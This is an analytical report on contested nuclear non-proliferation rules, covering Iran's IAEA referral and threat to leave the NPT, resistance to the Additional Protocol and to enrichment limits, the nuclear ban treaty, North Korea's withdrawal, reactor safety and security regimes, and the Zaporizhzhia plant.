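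The claim that access is impossible is partly credible at the bombed enrichment plants, where there may be unexploded munitions and contamination and a new strike is a real danger. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that five days before the vote President Trump said of one fortified mountain site, "We may hit Pickaxe very soon". But the claim of impossibility does not explain Iran's conduct elsewhere. By the IAEA's count, the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched, yet since February 2026 inspectors have reached only the three units at Bushehr. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April but let inspectors in at the start of June, so access under threat was evidently possible there. According to Murphy, the four Western governments also quote Grossi as saying that no technical reason now keeps inspectors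 out of the damaged sites.

The attacks also cannot excuse Iran's earlier non-compliance. The day before they began, the Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. Najafi's point about diversion sets too high a standard. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act when the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, so the agency does not have to prove that diversion took place. If it did, a state could prevent the Board from acting by keeping inspectors out.

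The sponsors of the referral say that the Board was, if anything, slow. The IAEA Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of all four sponsors, lists the meetings since June 2025 at which the Board put off the report to give Iran time. If the Board can postpone this duty for fifteen months, politics can easily influence when it reports. The sponsors present the delay as patience, but Iran could as easily argue that they timed the referral for political reasons.

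Iran's better argument is that the Board did not mention the attacks in its June 2026 resolution. According to the IAEA, Grossi reminded the Board in June 2025 that, under the agency's own General Conference resolutions, an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law and the agency's Statute. The Board has made no comparable finding against Israel or the United States. Najafi called this rewarding aggression and punishing the victim. The accusation does not clear Iran, but nobody has really answered it.

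The timing of attacks on Iran has also damaged trust in inspection. Israel attacked a day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites, according to Mint. A government in Iran's position would have reason to worry about how its enemies use the agency's reports, even though the timing does not show that the agency colluded in the attacks. The agency has to report what it sees, and Israel and the United States had their own intelligence.

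### "Structural discrimination" and the threat to leave

After the referral, 130 Iranian lawmakers signed a statement calling for withdrawal from the NPT "in the shortest possible time". Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports that they complained of "structural discrimination" and of institutions unable to secure even Iran's minimum rights under the treaty. They gave four reasons:

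- International mechanisms had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities.
- Attackers had sabotaged or bombed those facilities and killed Iranian scientists.
- Iran had not received the peaceful benefits that Article IV promises.
- Other governments had misused IAEA inspections for espionage and political pressure.

The lawmakers conflated two complaints that have different standing under the NPT. The treaty has never included a guarantee to defend members from attack, so the bombing of Iran, however unlawful, did not breach it. The complaint about Article IV does concern a treaty commitment, but that commitment is conditional on non-proliferation, and Iran has made its own compliance hard to check. Iran has also received some of the benefits covered by Article IV, since Russia supplied and fuels its nuclear power station at Bushehr.

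"Structural discrimination" better describes Iran's position relative to Israel's. Iran accepted inspection and then lost safeguarded plants to an attack by a state that had never accepted any comparable duty. The lawmakers said that "maximum supervision" had brought Iran "not the slightest security". But supervision was well short of its maximum by the time of the first attack, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years earlier, in February 2021.

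By 20 September members had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and membership of the treaty, the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reported. Parliament cannot take the decision alone. Ebrahim Azizi, the committee chairman who promised a quick vote, said that leaving must be a "state-level decision", according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. As of late November no one had announced that Iran had given the three months' notice that Article X requires, so it remains bound by the treaty.

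Iran's leaders have good reasons to hesitate before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal would end Iran's safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as its membership, but it would not cancel earlier breaches. It would give Israel and the United States a further pretext to attack during the three-month notice period. It would also embarrass Russia, which defends Iran at the IAEA Board and, according to Kommersant, does not want it to leave. But threatening to withdraw does Iran little harm and gives other governments something to bargain over. The threat is likely to lose bargaining value as officials repeat it without acting.

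### Conduct or alliance?

Comparing countries that behaved alike but had different allies helps separate the effect of conduct from that of alliances. Brazil enriches uranium, has no Additional Protocol and has no nuclear-armed protector. It has faced no sanctions for this, because inspectors can account for its material. Iran, by contrast, has undeclared material, has a stock enriched to 60 per cent and has kept inspectors away from it. So enriching uranium outside the American alliance system does not by itself explain the campaign against Iran. Pakistan's treatment also largely reflects conduct, since Khan's sales gave exporters a reason to refuse to supply it that they did not have with India.

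South Korea is a harder case for defenders of the system. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, without reporting the work to the IAEA. The agency's Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council for action. South Korea's conduct partly explains why it was treated differently from Iran. Its scientists had made only about 0.2 grams, too little for military use, and its government opened the laboratories to inspectors. But failing to declare enrichment is the same kind of breach at any scale, and an adversary of the United States would probably have received a formal finding of non-compliance.

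Good conduct was necessary for India's exemption but cannot have been sufficient. Many other countries had clean export records in 2008 and had never built a bomb, yet nobody offered them reactors on India's terms. They did not need those terms, but a good record can hardly explain why India got better ones than they had. India's size and its rivalry with China made the difference. Without its alliance, Australia would have an equally good record but would not be getting submarines. Belarus and the NATO countries that host nuclear weapons get their arrangements from a nuclear-armed patron, whatever their own record.

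Alliances matter most when the Security Council would have to act. A member with a veto can block action against itself and its partners, so the United States can protect Israel, and Russia and China can protect Iran from new sanctions. But Russia and China could not stop the bombing of Iran. The United States and Israel, which carried it out, are unlikely ever to face a binding resolution about it, although their targets included plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting until the week the bombing began.

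## How do states without nuclear weapons resist new rules?

States without nuclear weapons could not prevent the bombing of Iran, but they have more power over new non-proliferation rules because most of these rules need their consent. A government that objects can refuse to sign a new agreement, block a proposal in a body that works by consensus, or join others in writing a different treaty. It can also leave the NPT, though only North Korea has tried to do so.

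States without nuclear weapons often justify resisting new rules by saying that the rules are unfair. They may also have technology to protect, an industry to build or an enemy to worry about. One way to separate these motives is to check whether states with the same grievance but different interests behave alike.

### Declining the Additional Protocol

Iraq and North Korea did secret nuclear work while members of the NPT. Standard safeguards let inspectors visit only certain areas of declared sites (NTI, 2021). The IAEA Board responded in 1997 by approving a model for the Additional Protocol.

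| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and trade in specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points in declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places where they need to resolve a question |
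| Notice | Usually a day to a week | 24 hours, or as little as two if inspectors are already at the site |
| What the IAEA can conclude | Declared material has stayed in peaceful use | After a longer evaluation, all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use |

According to Hiroshima Prefecture, at the end of 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could conclude for 75 countries that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. If a state has no Additional Protocol, the agency can vouch only for the material that the government has declared, however cooperative the state is.

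Norwegian People's Aid counts 64 states without nuclear weapons that have nuclear facilities. Ten of them had no protocol in force at the end of 2025, and six of those, including Brazil and Egypt, had taken no steps towards one.

Brazil's stated reason is that the protocol is voluntary and should stay so. It opposes making the protocol the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil also said in its 2008 national defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament.

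Brazil also has technology to protect. Its navy developed the centrifuges that enrich its uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Under a protocol, Brazil would have to tell the IAEA where it makes centrifuge parts and what fuel research it is doing. In 2004, citing trade secrets, it put the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels so that inspectors couldn't see them. The agency eventually accepted a restricted view. The protocol allows governments to shield commercial secrets during a visit, so this concern is more a reason to negotiate the details than to refuse altogether.

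South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and Austria all complain about slow disarmament, yet all four have a protocol in force. South Africa, which concluded its protocol in 2002, wants every state to have one. Unlike Brazil, none of the four now enriches uranium or is building a nuclear submarine. This suggests that unfairness alone does not explain Brazil's refusal and its naval and industrial interests matter a good deal. South Africa is an imperfect comparison because it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, which gave it a special reason to welcome inspectors.

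Brazil accepts intrusive inspection when its partner accepts the same. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, which by 2025 had carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 unannounced. These inspections concentrate on declared material, so they don't replace the protocol, but they show that Brazil doesn't object to foreign inspectors as such.

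Egypt's refusal has more to do with Israel. Egyptian governments have said for years that they will accept no further non-proliferation duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. Egypt has also refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and has not ratified the test-ban treaty. Neither treaty would expose any nuclear technology, so Egypt does not seem to be only protecting its laboratories, and the link to Israel looks genuine.

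Egypt may still have had activities it preferred not to discuss. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear experiments, though these were small and Egypt cooperated with the investigation. Refusing the protocol has done Egypt little harm, since Russia is building four power reactors for it at El Dabaa. The refusal has also achieved little, because Israel has not changed its position and can more easily argue that its neighbours' signatures are not enough while Egypt has no protocol.

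### Blocking limits on enrichment

By early 2004 the discovery of Iran's hidden plants and A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology had persuaded many governments that the NPT was too permissive about enrichment.

In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) take place only in plants under multinational control. In February 2004 President George W. Bush suggested a simpler rule, that exporters refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. In 2006 the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands offered backup fuel supplies to states that chose not to enrich or reprocess themselves.

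Many developing states saw a second division in these plans. The NPT had separated armed from unarmed states, and Bush's rule would have split the unarmed states into suppliers and customers. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan would have kept their enrichment plants, while Indonesia could not have imported the equipment to build one. Customers would also have depended on suppliers who might cut off their fuel over a political dispute. ElBaradei's plan was fairer in principle because it also called for multinational control of existing plants. But the states that owned those plants showed little interest in sharing them, so developing states had good reason to expect that the limits would apply only to states without plants.

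Most of the objectors had no plans to enrich uranium. A country with one or two reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it, so they had little commercial reason to object. They were defending their right under Article IV, one of the few solid gains that states without nuclear weapons had made in 1968, and they did not want to trade it for a promise of fuel.

A smaller group of states cared more about commerce. Canada, a large uranium exporter, resisted Bush's ban in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it might one day want to enrich its own uranium. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had similar ambitions. When the Suppliers Group finally agreed on criteria for enrichment exports in 2011, it asked buyers to have an Additional Protocol but accepted a regional inspection system for the time being, which suited Argentina and Brazil. As an American ally, Canada had no obvious grievance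 about the nuclear order, so its resistance is evidence that states also oppose new rules for commercial reasons.

The IAEA fuel bank succeeded because it dropped the demand that countries give up making their own nuclear fuel. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million for a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA would own, if governments contributed another $100 million. Developing countries on the IAEA's Board held up the plan in June 2009 because they feared it would be used to deny them their own fuel plants. The Board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Under the decision, members kept all their rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel plants.

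A state can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- A supplier has interrupted fuel deliveries to its power plant, and it cannot replace them on the market or through another government.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared material, and no safeguards problem in that state is before the Board.

The buyer pays the market price and does not have to give up enriching uranium itself. Kazakhstan hosts the bank, which received its uranium in late 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor. No state is known to have bought from it.

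Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six that abstained, which fits the view that their objections were partly commercial. For most other developing states, removing the threat to their rights was enough. But the bank leaves out most of what Bush had wanted. It weakens one reason for building an enrichment plant, the fear of losing supplies, but does not stop a state from building one.

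American governments have since pursued limits country by country. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia would not, and its talks with the United States stalled for several years before the two governments declared them complete in November 2025, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. The same month, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Developing states that had warned of a divide between suppliers and customers can reasonably see this as confirmation that American allies get better terms.

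Iran revived the idea of joint ownership in May 2025, while under pressure to stop enriching uranium. In talks with the United States, it suggested a regional project in which it would enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent for its Arab neighbours. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have provided money and gained access to Iranian technology. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the partners would also have been better able to see what Iran was doing. The plan would have kept enrichment in Iran, which the American government said it could not accept, and the war the following month ended the talks.

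### Writing a rival treaty

The campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons began with the Red Cross, campaigners and a group of governments asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Arms control talks dealt instead with missiles, warhead numbers and strategic stability, on which the armed states had most of the expertise. In 2010 the NPT Review Conference expressed deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences on these consequences in 2013 and 2014. Doctors and relief agencies told the delegates that no government or aid organisation could cope with the aftermath.

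These governments went to the General Assembly to avoid the Review Conference's consensus rule, since they needed only a majority there. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did.

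The treaty has no privileged class of members. It bans every party from developing, testing, making, acquiring, possessing or stockpiling nuclear weapons, and from using them or threatening to. Parties may not host another state's weapons or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state may join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them under a plan with a deadline. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land.

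By its first Review Conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, the TPNW had 75 parties and 26 further signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Forty-six states attended as observers, but Japan and the NATO members did not (Jiji Press).

The conference adopted a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a mistaken idea that threatens everyone's survival. Members promised to keep stigmatising the possession of nuclear weapons by any state and to seek dialogue with the states that have them, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). They agreed on a voluntary scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear weapons with donors, but postponed a trust fund for the same purpose and set up a committee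 to work on it.

The declaration also called on armed states to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and warned about artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems. Six months earlier, a passage on human control was cut from the NPT members' final draft. The TPNW conference could adopt one because the armed states were not there to object.

#### The objections

Critics of the TPNW say its inspection rules are too weak. An unarmed state that had an Additional Protocol when the treaty took effect in January 2021 must keep it, but one without a protocol needs only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Brazil, which has signed but not ratified the TPNW, could join without accepting the protocol. Supporters reply that the NPT's standard is no higher, and that a state giving up nuclear weapons would have to accept stricter checks.

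At the end of 2025, 53 of the TPNW's 74 members (72 per cent) had both agreements in force, compared with 73 per cent of all non-nuclear-armed states, which gives little support to either side. However, Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, credits it with getting six states to bring comprehensive safeguards into force.

The treaty says much less about how inspectors would check that an armed state had destroyed its weapons. Article 4, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires members to designate "a competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate and verify the destruction. Supporters argue that nobody could write detailed procedures for arsenals whose owners refused to attend the negotiations. That is a fair explanation, but an armed state that wanted to disarm would still need those procedures before it could trust a rival to do the same.

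The main objection to the treaty concerns deterrence. On the day of the vote in 2017, Britain, France and the United States said they would never join, arguing that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. Allies under American protection would have to give it up to join, because the treaty forbids members to encourage another state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons on their behalf. Supporters reply that the peace may have owed a lot to luck, and that fallout and famine would reach countries that had no say in the risk. Decades without nuclear war are consistent with both accounts.

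Western governments also argue that the treaty puts pressure on democracies, where campaigners can work freely, but very little on Russia, China or North Korea. Supporters say that the ban applies to everyone, but their own evidence partly supports the complaint. WPXI reports that Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave two examples of the conference's influence on armed states: Britain had opened an inquiry concerning veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for test victims. Both countries are democracies, and both measures concern past tests rather than current arsenals.

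The armed states also say that the TPNW divides the NPT's members and competes with it. Supporters present the TPNW as a way of carrying out the NPT's Article VI, and participants in the TPNW's 2026 review conference again called the treaty complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. So far the evidence favors the supporters, since no state has left the NPT for the TPNW and many TPNW members still work within both. For example, Do Hung Viet presided over the NPT conference in May and spoke for Vietnam at the TPNW conference in December.

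Japan's objection is more practical. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced on 24 November that Japan would not observe the conference, and stressed that a world without nuclear weapons requires the involvement of the states that have them (News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*). He is right that the ban cannot remove any warheads without those states. But the five nuclear-weapon states do take part in the NPT conferences, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed document.

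#### Protest or commitment?

Supporters of the ban cite both unfairness and security. They resent the armed states' unkept disarmament promises and fear the effects of a nuclear war. Joining is weak evidence of how strongly they feel, because most parties give up almost nothing. Nearly all had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and their only new reporting duty is usually a single declaration.

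States with more to lose by joining have been less willing to do so. At least 21 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty have neither signed nor ratified it. Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia voted for it in 2017 but never signed. Sweden also voted for it, decided in 2019 not to sign for the time being, and joined NATO in 2024 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None of the 33 states under an ally's nuclear protection has joined the treaty. Dislike of the nuclear order has thus been enough to get governments to vote for the ban, but those with a serious security interest at stake have generally put that interest first.

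### Leaving the NPT

North Korea has twice invoked Article X, the exit clause, which requires three months' notice.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, citing American-South Korean military exercises and what it called the agency's lack of impartiality. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

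The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and stopped oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

Many lawyers rejected this calculation, because a suspended notice may have lapsed and the events that North Korea cited in 2003 were different from those of ten years earlier. But NPT members never decided the question. At their next meeting, in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to rule on whether it was still a member. Accepting the withdrawal would have meant approving an exit by a state already in breach of its safeguards agreement, while rejecting it would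 have left the treaty with a member that openly built nuclear weapons.

The IAEA Board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed action and the council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since April 2009, so they have to rely on satellite images and other remote sources. In 2025 these showed a new building at Yongbyon resembling a known enrichment plant.

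Since 2003 Japan, South Korea and Western states have tried to make it harder for a state that has broken the treaty's rules to withdraw from it. In 2025 the Vienna Group of Ten, made up mostly of Western states, proposed that nuclear material acquired for peaceful use under the treaty stay under safeguards after a state leaves. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that China and Russia have been cautious about such ideas, and that Brazil and the non-aligned states object to tighter conditions because withdrawal is a right.

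The treaty's text supports the non-aligned states, since Article X sets no penalty for withdrawal and lets the departing state judge whether its supreme interests are in danger. These states also worry about accepting another restriction when the nuclear-armed states have accepted none. But the Vienna Group's proposal would leave the right to withdraw intact. It would only stop a government from using the treaty to obtain nuclear material and then leaving with it. Such a withdrawal would threaten North Korea's neighbours without nuclear weapons at least as much as the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Iran's parliament is now considering withdrawal bills, and the treaty's members still have not agreed how to respond to a withdrawal.

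North Korea said it was acting for its security. Its fear of attack was probably real, because the United States had named it part of an "axis of evil" in 2002 and was about to invade Iraq. The timing suggests that it also wanted to hide its nuclear work, since both announcements came soon after others had detected undeclared activity. It froze its plutonium programme for about eight years, which suggests that it would accept some limits in return for fuel and better relations. But it pursued enrichment during the same period, so it was probably never willing to give up the option of building nuclear weapons entirely.

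Unfairness explains very little about why states leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or why their publics want nuclear weapons. Most non-aligned states share the complaint about unequal rules, and none of them has followed North Korea in leaving the treaty. Public support for acquiring nuclear weapons is high in South Korea, an American ally that has fared rather well under the rules, and North Korea's weapons are the likelier reason. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, 76.2 per cent of respondents favoured a national nuclear arsenal, and 68.1 per cent still did if it would bring international sanctions.

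## Are reactor safety and nuclear security rules contested for the same reason?

Mostly they are not. Safety rules apply to all states alike, and the United States led the opposition to the most serious attempt to toughen them. Security rules, which cover theft and sabotage, also formally treat states equally, but many governments resented a series of nuclear security summits to which they were not invited. The divide between nuclear-armed and other states has entered the safety debate mainly because nuclear-armed states have attacked or seized nuclear sites in Ukraine and Iran.

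### How the safety convention works

Governments wrote the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. By 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). It commits them to general principles, such as an independent regulator, careful siting and preparation for emergencies, and covers only civilian nuclear power plants on land.

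The technical detail is in the IAEA's safety standards, which are voluntary. Many governments write them into national law, but the convention does not require it.

Every three years each party submits a report on how it manages safety, and the others question and criticise it at a review meeting. If many of them raise the same concern, the government knows it has a problem, but nobody can order it to change. According to U.S. Congress' *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the document that presented the treaty to American legislators, safety was expected to rise through "self-improvement" and periodic reviews, and the United States needed no new legislation to comply.

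Japan's experience shows how little this can achieve. In 2010 the Japanese government reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Hibbs judges in retrospect that Japan had fallen short on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors check a government's claims for themselves and can report the government to the agency's Board. The safety convention treats all its parties alike, but it is much more lenient than safeguards are.

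### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an amendment to the convention's article on reactor design. Two-thirds of the parties voting at the 2014 review meeting agreed to hold a conference on it. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration instead of the amendment. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) gives both texts.

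| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Prevent accidents, and avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time | Much the same |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives in order to find and make "appropriate" improvements | Reassess regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
| Legal force | Binding on parties that ratified it | A political commitment |

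The objection was mainly about cost. The United States, the world's largest producer of nuclear power, had many old reactors, and American experts said owners might have to close plants if the convention required major rebuilding. European regulators had made companies upgrade their plants for years, which the companies could afford more easily when they were regulated monopolies. American companies sold power in competitive markets, and their regulators preferred cheaper measures that they considered effective.

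The amendment asked for "appropriate" improvements, a term the parties would have had to define later. It did not say that old plants must match new ones. The American worry was therefore about how others might interpret the text. That is a reasonable worry about a binding treaty, but it is weaker than a claim that the amendment would have closed reactors. Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). They had some evidence for this, since an amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties. A 2005 amendment to the separate convention on protecting nuclear material had still not taken effect, and would not until 2016.

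Reactor makers also had a stake in the rules. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian companies put a "core catcher" outside it. Each maker wanted its government to prevent a rule that favoured a rival's design. Hibbs says only that these commercial interests may have influenced governments.

Governments did not divide according to whether they had nuclear weapons. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that the United States opposed the amendment, along with Russia, by then sceptical of a binding change, and Canada, which has no nuclear weapons. France has nuclear weapons, but its regulator supported the amendment, as did most European governments. The three opponents all had large fleets of older reactors, which explains their position better than their military status does.

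Switzerland could have forced a vote on the amendment but accepted the declaration instead. France's regulator regretted that the declaration "does not strengthen the legal obligations" of the parties. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, replied that the opponents could have refused to ratify a stricter text. The Swiss were probably right to settle. The amendment would have bound mainly European states, whose rules already contained similar goals, and the convention had no way of enforcing it even on them. The declaration also put the goals on the agenda of every later review.

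Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, chaired the 2015 conference as Argentina's ambassador. He told delegates that a "two tiered" safety regime would be a clear loss. Governments avoided one by giving up a binding rule, whereas in 1968 they had accepted two classes of state in order to get binding rules on weapons.

The American government has since made the sovereignty argument against much milder texts. It voted with Russia, Belarus and China against a General Assembly resolution on the long-term effects of Chernobyl, which passed with 97 votes. According to Kyiv Post's *US Votes Against UN Resolution on Chornobyl Disaster*, the American delegate objected to the resolution's references to the UN's development goals, not to nuclear safety.

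### "Highest" or "appropriate" standards?

Developing countries have a different worry, raised at the NPT Review Conference in May 2026. The first draft called for the "highest" levels of safety and security. Brazil's delegate said that governments disagree about what these are, "especially regarding other countries' activities", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). He wanted to return to the 2010 wording, "appropriate and effective levels", and Argentina agreed. Canada answered that the IAEA's members write the standards together from experience, so encouraging countries to meet them does not impose anyone's private view.

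Canada is right about how the standards are developed, and a reactor accident in Brazil could also affect Argentina. But Brazil had some reason to be wary. Earlier in the same meeting, the British delegate had proposed language on "full adherence to the highest levels of safety, security and safeguards", and then said that the NPT gives no standalone right to enrich uranium. A government that enriches uranium could easily conclude that others would use a vague safety standard to restrict its access to technology. Brazil's objection to a safety rule therefore stems partly from the older dispute over non-proliferation.

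Cameroon was more concerned with money. It asked that security requirements apply without discrimination and take account of developing countries' circumstances. It also asked for technical and financial help for poorer states to join the safety and security conventions. The same requirement costs a small regulator proportionately more than a large one, so this complaint would arise even if no country had nuclear weapons.

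### The summits most states could not attend

President Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The United States chose the guests. For *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit*, Matchett (2018) interviewed Gary Samore and Laura Holgate, two American officials who had worked on the summits. Samore told her that the aim was to focus "on the countries that really count", and that larger meetings were less efficient and more open to spoilers. The planners first thought of inviting 25 states but ended up with more than 50, deliberately varied by region and politics.

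Invitations to the Nuclear Security Summits did not follow NPT membership. India, Israel and Pakistan attended regularly although they had never joined the treaty, while Iran, a member, did not, as The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Security Summit Alone Won't Stop Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) complains. According to NTI, the Obama administration left out Iran, North Korea and Syria because they were violating their international obligations. Invitations also did not depend on having nuclear material to protect. Tabatabai and Pomper note in *Bringing Iran into the Nuclear Security Summit* that Gabon attended in 2014 although it was far from having a power reactor.

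The summits achieved a good deal. Participants removed more than 1,500 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian use, enough for dozens of weapons, and set up training centres around the world. Willing states could also make specific joint pledges, called "gift baskets", without waiting for everyone else. By their own estimate, the participants controlled almost 98 per cent of the world's nuclear material, which supports Samore's view that a small group could do most of what was needed.

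The summit participants struggled to extend that work to other countries. They took three of the main pledges to the IAEA and invited all its members to sign, but by 2018 only one had attracted any state that had been left out of the summits. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that at an IAEA ministerial meeting in December 2016, states that had not been invited to the summits refused to build on their conclusions, and the resulting statement was weak. Grossi said in 2016 that diplomats in Vienna could not even mention the summits, because some delegation would ask why it should take instructions from "a club of 53 nations".

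Matchett compares non-aligned states that were invited to the summits with those that were not. Excluded states led the criticism, while Egypt and Brazil, which were invited, avoided criticizing the summits strongly. Both are among the most persistent critics of the NPT's inequality, so if that inequality had been the main cause of the hostility, they should have been hostile too. American officials may have invited the governments they expected to cooperate, which weakens the comparison. But Egypt is a difficult partner on nuclear questions, and taking part does seem to have mattered.

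Some of the criticism did concern nuclear weapons. Global Issues' *Strange Spectacle* (2016) objects that the summits concentrated on civilian uranium, a small fraction of the world's weapons-usable material, and ignored both the arsenals and the large military stocks. This is a fair point about unequal treatment, because a rule that covers only civilian material applies to everyone on paper but leaves out most of the material the armed states own. At the summits, Brazil and Egypt sponsored their own pledge on disarmament concerns.

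The final summit produced action plans for five existing bodies: the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships, one against nuclear terrorism and one against weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA, which has nearly universal membership, became the main forum. Holgate estimated that opening the summits to all states would have added only about ten more. If so, the organisers could have avoided much of the resentment with little added difficulty, especially since the most useful pledges didn't need everyone's agreement.

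### Attacks on nuclear plants

In March 2022, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors are shut down, but electric pumps must still cool the fuel. In one week of April 2026, the plant twice lost all outside power and ran on diesel generators, according to an IAEA update relayed by the Stimson Center (2026). Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of attacking the site.

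Grossi responded first with seven "pillars" of nuclear safety in any war. They cover intact buildings, working safety systems, staff free from pressure, outside power, supplies, radiation monitoring and contact with the regulator. In May 2023 he gave the Security Council five principles for Zaporizhzhia in particular:

- Nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it.
- Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from it.
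- Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
- Its essential safety systems need protection from attack and sabotage.
- Nobody should act in a way that undermines the other principles.

The principles don't specify who owns the Zaporizhzhia plant or who should leave it, which made them easier for Russia to tolerate and less satisfactory for Ukraine. In May 2026 the Delegation of Ukraine (2026) supported the principles but also wanted the Review Conference to call the plant a Ukrainian facility and demand that Russian forces withdraw.

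Russia had blocked the 2022 conference's final document over similar points. The document stressed the importance of control by "the competent authorities of Ukraine", according to Babel's *Russia has blocked the adoption of the final protocol*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Adoption at UN of Nuclear Disarmament Text* (2022) reports that the Russian delegate called the paragraphs he opposed "blatantly political".

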